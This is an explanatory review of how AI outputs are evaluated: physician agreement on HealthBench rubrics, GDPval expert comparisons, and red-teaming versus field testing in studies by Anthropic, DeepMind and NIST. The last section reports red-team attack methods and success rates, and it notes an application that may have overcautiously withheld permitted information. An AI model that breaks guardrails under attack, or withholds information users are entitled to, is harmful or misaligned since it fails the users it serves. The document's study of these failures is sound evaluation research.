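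Where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity, graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty. The odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), which is consistent with a small effect in either direction. The graders did not have to settle the medical question, and two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply admits the evidence is unclear. Agreement is harder when a user leaves out information, for example by asking whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning any other medicines. One physician may accept a sound general answer, while the other fails it for not asking about them.

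A benchmark designer could reduce disagreement by filling in the missing details. I doubt this would be worth it in most cases, because real users often leave out details and models need to handle such prompts. The gain would probably also be small, since the uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

### How the automated grader compared

Physicians can't grade every reply from every new model, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, as its automated grader. The usual measure of its agreement with physicians is macro-F1. The F1 for "met" combines the fraction of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agreed with and the fraction of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader agreed with. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A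 perfect match gives a macro-F1 of 1.

Agnoli and colleagues checked the grader on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples. Its agreement with physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 between physicians. On this measure, the grader can substitute for a physician about as well as another physician could.

That is a limited achievement when physicians disagree so often. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, examined the 5,105 replies that GPT-4.1 and two physicians had all checked for factual errors:

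| | Neither physician found an error | Physicians split | Both physicians found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader found no error | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Grader found an error | 221 | 208 | 205 |

These counts imply that the grader agreed with any given physician 79% of the time, and the two physicians agreed with each other 75% of the time. But most of that agreement comes from replies that the grader and both physicians passed. Both physicians found an error in 451 replies, and the grader passed 246 (55%) of those. The physicians were not very consistent at finding errors either. At least one found an error in 1,709 replies, but both did in only 26% of those.

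The data include no independent record of which replies had errors. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the grader could therefore have been right about anywhere from 66% to 100% of the 5,105 replies with the same level of agreement with physicians. The lower figure assumes that the grader was wrong whenever the three verdicts were not unanimous. Neither extreme is plausible, but agreement figures can't narrow the range.

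Physicians can set a firmer standard by resolving their disagreements. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians do this for a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations. Nine automated graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 in macro-F1 against the agreed verdicts, while the macro-F1 between two individual physicians was only 0.756. This comparison favors the graders, because a physician would probably also match the agreed verdicts better than a colleague's individual verdicts.

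In the Japanese study, when two physicians graded the same reply, the resulting scores differed by an average of 0.235, where the maximum score is 1. That gap could easily be larger than the difference between two models, although averaging over many conversations makes an overall score more stable.

### Agreement in newer rubric studies

HealthBench's grading data show how far physicians agree when they apply someone else's criteria, but not whether they would write the same criteria themselves. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, using 823 segments of clinical encounters. For each segment, two clinicians each independently wrote a rubric for an AI system's notes on the conversation. An automated grader then used each rubric to rank the same ten notes. Shah and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1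 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The newer studies measured agreement on different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable:

| Study | What the experts did separately | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two groups of physicians judged whether replies met given criteria | Macro-F1 0.706 to 0.837, depending on the model that wrote the replies |
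| Hisada and colleagues, grading | Two physicians judged whether replies met given criteria | 75.6%, kappa 0.51 |
| Hisada and colleagues, reviewing | Two physicians judged whether the criteria themselves needed changes | 93.7%, kappa near zero |
| Shah and colleagues | Two clinicians wrote rubrics, which a grader used to rank notes | Median tau 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the system's version |

ClinConsensus is the largest of these comparisons. A group of 90 physicians, most of them residents, and a group of 45 more senior physicians both graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this gave 82,500 matched decisions per group. The average macro-F1 was 0.772, higher than HealthBench's 0.681. However, both groups marked just over half of the criteria as met, and macro-F1 tends to be higher when the two verdicts are about equally common. Agreement was lowest on broadly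 plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This fits the HealthBench finding about borderline replies.

ClinConsensus also shows how much a score can depend on the grader. GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. GPT-4.1 was more lenient than physicians on HealthBench's factual check, passing 88% of replies when they passed 79%. Zheng and colleagues came closer to the physicians' grading with a much smaller model trained on physicians' verdicts. Rankings changed less than scores, since four of the top five models were the same whether this model or GPT-5.1 did the grading.

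In the study of clinical notes, agreement fell as the notes improved. Median tau between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the system and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.55 means two rubrics put 78% of pairs of notes in the same order, and a tau of 0.4 means 70%. Over the same period the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, which left smaller differences between notes for the rubrics to measure. Experts seem much better at separating good work from bad than at ranking several good pieces.

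Putting a clinician's judgement into a rubric was also difficult. Before writing a rubric, each clinician picked the best and worst of a few notes. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the grader scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created passed, though some of the failures may have been drafts that the clinician later fixed. The maker of the note-taking system funded the study. The rubrics concern records for clinicians, so the results may not apply to advice for patients.

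The near-zero kappa in the Japanese study measures agreement between two physicians who reviewed the criteria before anybody used them for scoring. They checked 1,020 criteria that a specialist had already revised, and both approved 955. Hisada and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rarely the physicians objected, and treat the 93.7% agreement as a sign that the criteria were good.

That is fair, but the figures also imply that the two reviewers gave the same verdict on only one of the 65 criteria that either of them flagged. Some flags may have been matters of taste, but a team that relied on one reviewer would have missed many of them.

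### Expert opinion, guidelines and patients

*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) argues that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of high-quality clinical evidence, and so risks building in regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench's physicians didn't clearly explain why they gave some criteria more weight than others. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines, the recommendations that professional societies and health authorities publish.

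The Japanese study found examples of both problems. In one conversation about chest pain, the original criterion required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. After a plain translation into Japanese, none of 54 replies met it, but 48 of the same replies did once physicians changed the number to Japan's 119. More than a third of the problems that reviewers corrected were faults in HealthBench's own rubrics. One rubric, for example, both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advice to stop the same medication.

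The best reply to the objection is that physicians mostly draw on guidelines already. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built from clinicians' own chats with a model. They traced about 86% of its criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. The figure may not hold for the original HealthBench, and they don't offer it as a defence. They suspect that physicians asked to write criteria fall back on official documents and leave out what they know from practice.

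Following guidelines can also lead to worse treatment. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swollen ankles, and furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on medical literature, followed the guidelines and recommended more furosemide. Her physician had recognised the swelling as a side effect, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and this worked. A rubric written strictly from the guidelines could have marked the physician's better plan as wrong.

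Linking criteria to evidence at least lets others check them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) ties each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a source document. Its automated grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians, although agreement was lower on how well replies applied the evidence. Its developers caution that the results do not establish clinical effectiveness.

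Kaul and Khurshid would prefer to test models against what happened to real patients. They started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of which nominally concerned treatment. Of these, 89% took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes.

Patient outcomes would show whether the recommended treatment works, but a patient also has to understand the advice and act on it. None of the papers cited here compared rubric scores with what patients understood or did. Researchers could make this comparison by giving patients high-scoring and low-scoring replies and asking what they would do next.

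The gap matters more now that developers also use rubrics to train models. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones and rewarded a model during training for meeting them. They tested the model with physician-written rubrics, including HealthBench's own. Since replies earn points for each item they cover, such training could well favour long, thorough answers. A frightened patient may take in less from a long answer than from a short one, and the rubric score would not measure that.

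## GDPval: blind comparison by experienced professionals

A reviewer who compares two finished pieces of work, instead of scoring one against a rubric, can consider anything, including faults a rubric might miss. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this method in *GDPval* to compare the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses. The study comes from OpenAI, which made four of the seven models tested.

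### From request to win rate

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One published task, for accountants, concerns the profit and loss of a music tour. Each writer supplies the request, any files needed and a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet. Other experts then check that the task is realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

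A model receives the same request and files and produces its own deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames and gave the unlabelled deliverables to other experts in the occupation, who ranked them and wrote down their reasons. Comparisons took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

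The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work, although many reports also count ties. If a model wins four of nine comparisons, ties one and loses four, its win rate is 44% and its rate of wins or ties is 56%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6% wins or ties.

### How often the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂, agreement is

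1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

and the figure for a deliverable is the average over all pairs of experts who graded it. Suppose three accountants compare a model's tour budget with a professional's. Two prefer the model's and the third calls it a tie, so the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0.5:

- First and second accountants: 1 − |1 − 1| = 1
- First and third: 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5
- Second and third: 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5

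Agreement is the average of the three, 0.67. If the third accountant had preferred the professional's budget, it would have been 0.33.

Across the published tasks, agreement between experts was 71%. With three experts per deliverable and no ties, that would mean they were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split two to one on the rest. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is fairly modest for people who spent over an hour on each comparison.

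Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Some of this agreement is probably due to chance, since GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% would give chance agreement of about 78% if there were no ties. Patwardhan and colleagues left out Cohen's kappa because their three verdicts form an ordered scale, but a weighted version of kappa can handle such scales and would have helped here.

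OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. By the same formula, it agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A grader could exceed 71% by reliably siding with the majority of experts. In the example with verdicts of 1, 1 and 0.5, the three accountants had an average agreement of 0.67 with one another, but a grader that chose the model's budget would average 0.83 with them.

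### Style, formatting and the size of a loss

Removing the labels did not fully hide where each output came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GPT-5 was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors, but lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed it to inspect its pages as images, check its work for correctness and avoid unnecessary words. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions also covered correctness, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

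Some of this is legitimate rather than bias, because a client who receives a report full of black squares has good reason to complain. But a single choice mixes appearance with accuracy. An expert might prefer a good-looking budget with a small error to an ugly one that is correct. The win rate would not reveal the error, but a rubric with a criterion for the correct total would.

Rubrics can err in the other direction. In *MKA*, a Google DeepMind study, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) graded Gemini 4 Carbon's work on GDPval's public tasks against the rubrics released with them. The model earned 88.1% of the points when it could view images and 88.2% when it could not. They attribute the similar scores to the important inputs being in spreadsheets and machine-readable text. Another possible reason is that the rubrics give little weight to appearance, which experts clearly noticed when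 comparing whole deliverables.

Choosing the better of two pieces of work also doesn't record how bad the other one was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", which covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Around half described the work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23%, the experts reversed the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. A win rate counts all of these as losses, although an employer could use the acceptable work and might face a lawsuit over the catastrophic work.

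### The latest win rates

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, expert human judges rated GPT-5.2 Thinking's work as good as or better than a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. Higher figures followed in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), published on April 23:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
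| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The April results table does not identify the graders. If a model did the grading, part of the rise since December could come from the change of grader. GDPval's automated grader agreed less well with experts when grading strong OpenAI models, and earlier research found that models often favour their own answers.

Newer models are harder to compare with professionals. The table of professional results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, does not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran its own adaptation of the benchmark and rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system from chess, and by the usual formula a 45-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 56% of comparisons between the two. The gap does not measure how often either model would beat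 a professional.

A model's win rate also depends on whether the professionals it is compared with used AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the open-weight model GLM 5.2 with experts on the 220 public tasks, using deliverables the experts had made alone and others they had made with AI. According to an automated judge, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work about half as often as the unassisted work. As more professionals use AI, a high win rate against unassisted work becomes a less useful guide to whether a model could replace them.

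### Automated judges and expert preferences

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested automated judges on this kind of choice a year before GDPval. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their field, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When told to act as an expert, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

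The four-point gain from the instruction is one pair in 25, so it could easily be noise. The written reasons are more informative. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts often wanted a short answer that a client could absorb. One psychologist thought that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such dangers.

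Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to ten laypeople per field. GPT-4, without the expert instruction, agreed with the laypeople 80% of the time in both fields, more than it agreed with the experts. This suggests that laypeople and experts quite often preferred different answers. A team that uses an automated judge in place of experts could therefore end up with judgments closer to lay preferences. But the laypeople only compared answers on a screen, so their choices don't show which answers would have helped them.

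Later automated judges have not clearly closed the gap when choosing between whole pieces of work. Zeinali and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as their judge, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%. The judge was also given the task's rubric, and the check treated wins and ties as the same verdict, both of which should make agreement easier. However, Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might do better.

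### Grading one criterion at a time

Experts agree far more often when they check work against a list of criteria. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tasks that depend on visual material such as blueprints, X-rays and maps, with an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria each. For 50 of the tasks, three experts separately graded a model's deliverable without knowing which model had made it. They agreed on 99.8% of verdicts by GDPval's formula, which equals percent agreement for pass-or-fail verdicts. An automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.91), although it marked as passed 7% of the criteria that most of the experts had marked as failed.

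| Study | Question for the grader | Experts with one another | Automated grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians | Which answer is better? | 75% | 64–68% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, psychologists | Which answer is better? | 72% | 60–64% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better, or is it a tie? | 71% | 66% |
| Zeinali and colleagues | Is the model's deliverable at least as good? | – | 72% |
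| Singh and colleagues | Does the deliverable meet this criterion? | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Google DeepMind's questions were narrower, so the high agreement in the last row does not show that it found better experts or built a much better grader. Singh and colleagues point out that near-unanimity is to be expected when the criteria are objective checks of values, required fields and formatting rules. Three accountants should almost always agree on whether a budget puts the tour's net profit at $84,000, give or take 1%, but they might disagree about which of two budgets they would rather send to the tour's manager.

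Much of the judgement happens before grading starts, when the expert writing the rubric decides what the right figure is, which features deserve a criterion and how many points each is worth. A second expert reviewed every task, but might have written a rubric that ranked the work differently, as often happened with the clinical notes. Singh and colleagues also limited the comparison to the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement on minor points of formatting could be lower.

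Treating one professional's financial model, the spreadsheet used to value a company, as the correct answer can hide how much judgement went into it. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took valuations of the same company by different professionals and graded each against the other as if it were the answer key. In the median comparison, only a third of the quantities fell within the usual tolerances. Analysts can largely look up the risk-free interest rate, and 66% of pairs agreed on it. Only 24% agreed on the resulting share price, and 13% on the discount rate, which reflects how risky the analyst thinks the company is. These figures come from comparing the spreadsheets directly, so careless grading can't explain the disagreement.

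Lu and colleagues therefore check accounting rules exactly but compare several of the judgement-based figures with ranges drawn from professional practice. They use an automated judge for qualities such as the reasoning behind a forecast. In a test with 55 people, senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Scores that follow experience this closely are better evidence that a method measures skill than agreement between graders. The best of 24 AI agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, below every senior analyst. The agents had at most 30 minutes and no internet access, so the result is not directly comparable with GDPval's. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a win rate of around 85% across many occupations means AI matches senior professionals in each of them.

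### The missing client

GDPval's graders share an occupation with the person who wrote the task, but they don't use the work themselves. For example, no tour manager relies on the budget, and no colleague has to update it a month later. Singh and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also graded outputs without studying their use. Zeinali and colleagues put a dollar value on each successful deliverable, but calculated it from the professional's hours and the occupation's median wage, without observing whether anyone found the work useful.

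Patwardhan and colleagues come closest to the question of use with an estimate of how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional reviews the model's work and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. With a win rate *w*, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, the review takes 109, and the professional's own work takes 404, with *w* at 0.39. The total is about 360 minutes, which is 11% less than the professional would take alone, even though GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the professional.

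The estimate assumes that the professional can recognise inadequate work. GDPval's graders had a second deliverable to compare it with, which someone using a model at work would normally lack. The formula also assigns no cost to errors the reviewer misses, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive.

In other respects the estimate may be too pessimistic, because a professional could often correct a flawed draft instead of starting again. But real requests are vaguer than GDPval's, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. A study that tracked how the deliverables were used could record how much colleagues had to correct, whether clients accepted the work and which errors were found later.

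## Red-teaming compared with testing by ordinary users

GDPval's graders compared work that models had done in response to ordinary professional requests, whereas red-teamers try to make a model fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had both red-teamers and ordinary users test the same applications in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Earlier studies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that it can be hard to agree on whether an attack has worked.

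### How a red-team exercise works

The organisers start by choosing which harms to look for and what would count as a failure. For a meal-planning chatbot, one failure might be a recipe with an ingredient the user has ruled out. They then recruit testers and write instructions, which may set a broad aim or assign each tester a particular harm. Testers usually choose their own wording and adapt it as the conversation goes on. Software records every dialogue.

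Reviewers who did not write the prompts then read the dialogues and judge whether each attempt succeeded. This helps because a tester who has spent an hour trying to get a bad answer may be too ready to see one. The organisers get examples for developers to study and a success rate, the share of attempts that produced a failure. Red-teaming is expert review only if the people involved have relevant professional knowledge, and many red teams include people who don't.

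### Why a success rate is not a frequency

Suppose a meal-planning chatbot has two faults. It occasionally includes an ingredient the user is allergic to, and it sometimes gets quantities wrong when the user says how many people are eating. A red team makes 200 attempts to trigger each fault. All the figures here are invented:

| | Allergy fault | Quantity fault |
|---|---|---|
| Successful red-team attempts | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
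| Ordinary conversations that mention an allergy or a number of people | 2% | 40% |
| Failure rate in those conversations | 0.5% | 1% |
| Failure rate in all ordinary conversations | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 10 | 400 |

The red team succeeds six times as often with the allergy fault as with the quantity fault, but users encounter the quantity fault 40 times as often as the allergy fault. How often users encounter a fault depends on how often they get into the relevant situation and how often the chatbot then fails. The red team's success rate measures neither, because testers create the situation on purpose and keep trying to make the chatbot fail.

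Red-teaming is still much better for finding the allergy fault. A test with 100 ordinary conversations has only a 1% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 conversations. A red-teamer who succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of finding it within ten. The allergy fault may also be more important to fix, since ten allergic reactions could easily do more harm than 400 dinners of the wrong size.

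### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers carried out 38,961 attacks on AI assistants. The workers chose their own topics, held short conversations and rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

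That figure depends heavily on how Anthropic ran the exercise. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which gave the assistant twice as many chances to fail. If each response had a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a four-turn conversation, with its eight responses, would contain at least one harmful response 34% of the time. The mix of workers also mattered, since about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to finish more paid tasks.

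To see whether others would agree with the workers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Agreement among the original worker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, the success-or-failure figure was 0.55. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so the 0.32 somewhat exaggerates the problem, but reviewers often disagreed even about whether an attack had succeeded.

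The choice of measure also affected the comparison between models. The workers' ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how hard it was to attack. An automated harmlessness score, however, showed that among models trained with human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack. Anthropic had trained those models to do well on that score, so the score probably overstates how hard they are to attack.

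Researchers still often leave unclear what counts as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 responses from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

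One evaluator rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), although the difference could be due to chance. Another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human reviewer found little difference (4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3). Some of the disagreement came from differences in what the evaluators counted. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, an evaluator that only checks for refusals counts the attack as successful, while one that checks whether the answer could cause harm may not.

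### Structured instructions and matched reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose what to attack, which left gaps. For example, the researchers saw no attacks involving code generation, although their models had been trained on some Python code. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried a more structured approach at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 dialogues with one of the company's models. Software generated each tester's instructions by combining up to five settings: the rule to break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

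This spread the attacks fairly evenly across groups, except where Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit enough people. It also let them study combinations of race and gender. They found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but the model treated some combinations worse than others. For instance, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers who chose their own targets might have produced too few dialogues about each combination to reveal these differences.

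Weidinger and colleagues also grouped the dialogues by topic, together with a sample of Anthropic's attacks and conversations that real users of a company's AI system had flagged for undesirable behaviour. The shares below follow from their counts:

| Topic | Anthropic's attacks | STAR's attacks | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | 0% | 13% |
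| Gender and race bias | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | under 1% |

The users' most common complaints were about advice, which neither red team examined much. The difference is partly due to study design, because STAR instructed many testers to look for racism and stereotypes, and its testers could not upload documents, which some real users can do. Flagged conversations are also an incomplete record, because users don't flag errors they fail to notice and are unlikely to complain about getting help they wanted with a crime.

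Two reviewers rated each STAR dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third reviewer, the arbitrator, read both explanations and gave a separate rating. When an attack targeted a demographic group, the reviewers normally belonged to that group. For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues also collected some ratings from people outside the group.

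Members of the targeted group judged a rule broken in 45% of cases. The rate for non-members is unclear, because the text gives 30% and a table gives 39%. Neither fits the table's separate figures, which are 41% for each of the two rules, since a combined rate can't be lower than both. Going by the separate figures, members were modestly more likely than non-members to judge the hate speech rule broken (50% against 41%), with little or no difference for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Matching the attackers to the group they targeted made no significant difference to their success.

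The higher rate among group members does not prove that they were more accurate, because there is no independent standard for what counts as hateful. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people affected have the better claim to decide. Members objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which suggests that they noticed things other reviewers missed.

Even with written rules and matched reviewers, agreement was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for whether the rules were broken. Reviewers disagreed, for instance, about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules. Arbitrators often identified the exact point in dispute, so the organisers can clarify the rule. This probably makes arbitration more useful than a majority vote.

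### NIST's ARIA pilot

Neither study had ordinary users try the same model under comparable conditions, but NIST's pilot did. In the pilot, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven applications covering three scenarios: telling people about a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. The scenarios were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. For example, a chatbot that avoids spoilers has to withhold some information while sharing the rest, much as one with access to private records would.

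NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran a short script of fixed prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their guardrails, the rules about what an application should and shouldn't tell users. In field testing, people used the applications for a task such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs, then filled in a questionnaire. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that red-teaming cannot give a complete picture of risk on its own because it is adversarial.

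*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red team was open to any adult living in the United States, not just specialists, and that 457 people enrolled. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published scores draw on the views of only 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers.

Seven trained annotators supplied the expert judgement. They answered the same questions about dialogues from all three kinds of test and were not told which kind they were reading, although attacks were often easy to recognise. An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Without the second criterion, a chatbot that refused every request would have no violations.

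This definition was not easy to apply. The pilot report from NIST (2025) lists 185 initial verdicts of "yes" on whether a guardrail violation had occurred, 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". Of the definite verdicts, 29% were "yes". After calibration, a step meant to make the annotators' judgements more consistent, there were 49 "yes" and 218 "no" verdicts, or 18% "yes". The second set is smaller and may cover different dialogues, so the fall does not show how many verdicts changed, but it is another reason to interpret violation rates cautiously.

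NIST published example scores for one application in each scenario. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher ones mean more risk:

| | Travel | TV series | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall, red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall, field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Annotators on guardrail violations, red-teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Annotators on guardrail violations, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
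| Testers' own views, red-teaming | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Testers' own views, field testing | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing scores across applications, because each application did a different task and the scores have no margins of error. Comparing the tests of a single application is more informative, though the missing margins of error are a problem there too.

In all three applications, annotators gave red-team dialogues higher scores for guardrail violations than ordinary users' dialogues, as one would expect, because the red-teamers were trying to cause violations. The difference was 0.45 points for the travel application, 1.74 for the meal planner and 2.14 for the TV application. Averaged across all questions, the annotators' scores for the two kinds of dialogue differed by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

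However, one question about low-value information accounts for much of that closeness. It scored 4.69 for red-teaming and about 7.4 for field testing in all three applications. The scores are probably this similar across unrelated applications because there was too little data, since annotators made only 65 annotations in that whole category. Without this question, the red-team dialogues score 0.7 to 1.0 points higher.

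The TV application is the only one that did worse overall with field testers than with red-teamers. Field testers found it unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, with a score of 5.00 on each. NIST did not ask red-teamers about these qualities, so part of the gap comes from the different questions. Part also comes from NIST taking the median of the field testers' five question scores but averaging the scores in the other groups. Averaging the field testers' scores as well would lower the application's overall field score from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below the red team's 3.55.

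Field testers and annotators also disagreed about guardrails in the TV application. The testers' median score for spoilers was 0.0, while annotators scored guardrail violations in the field dialogues at 3.26. The testers may have missed some spoilers, since someone who hasn't seen a series cannot always tell which detail gives away the plot. The median could also be 0.0 even if a few testers did notice spoilers. But the questionnaire covered only spoilers the application had revealed, while annotators also counted permitted information it had withheld. If the application was overcautious, both scores could be right, and the testers' complaints about incomplete answers would make sense.

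The meal planner did worst in model testing, which used scripted prompts. Annotators scored its failure to work as claimed at 9.00 there, compared with 3.15 in red-teaming and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, that the application may have struggled with automated prompts, or that the script may not have resembled real use. It is unclear from the published scores which explanation is right, and the high scores come from small samples. Field testers' satisfaction would be a poor guide to safety if they missed problems, and so would the scripted test if it did not resemble real use.

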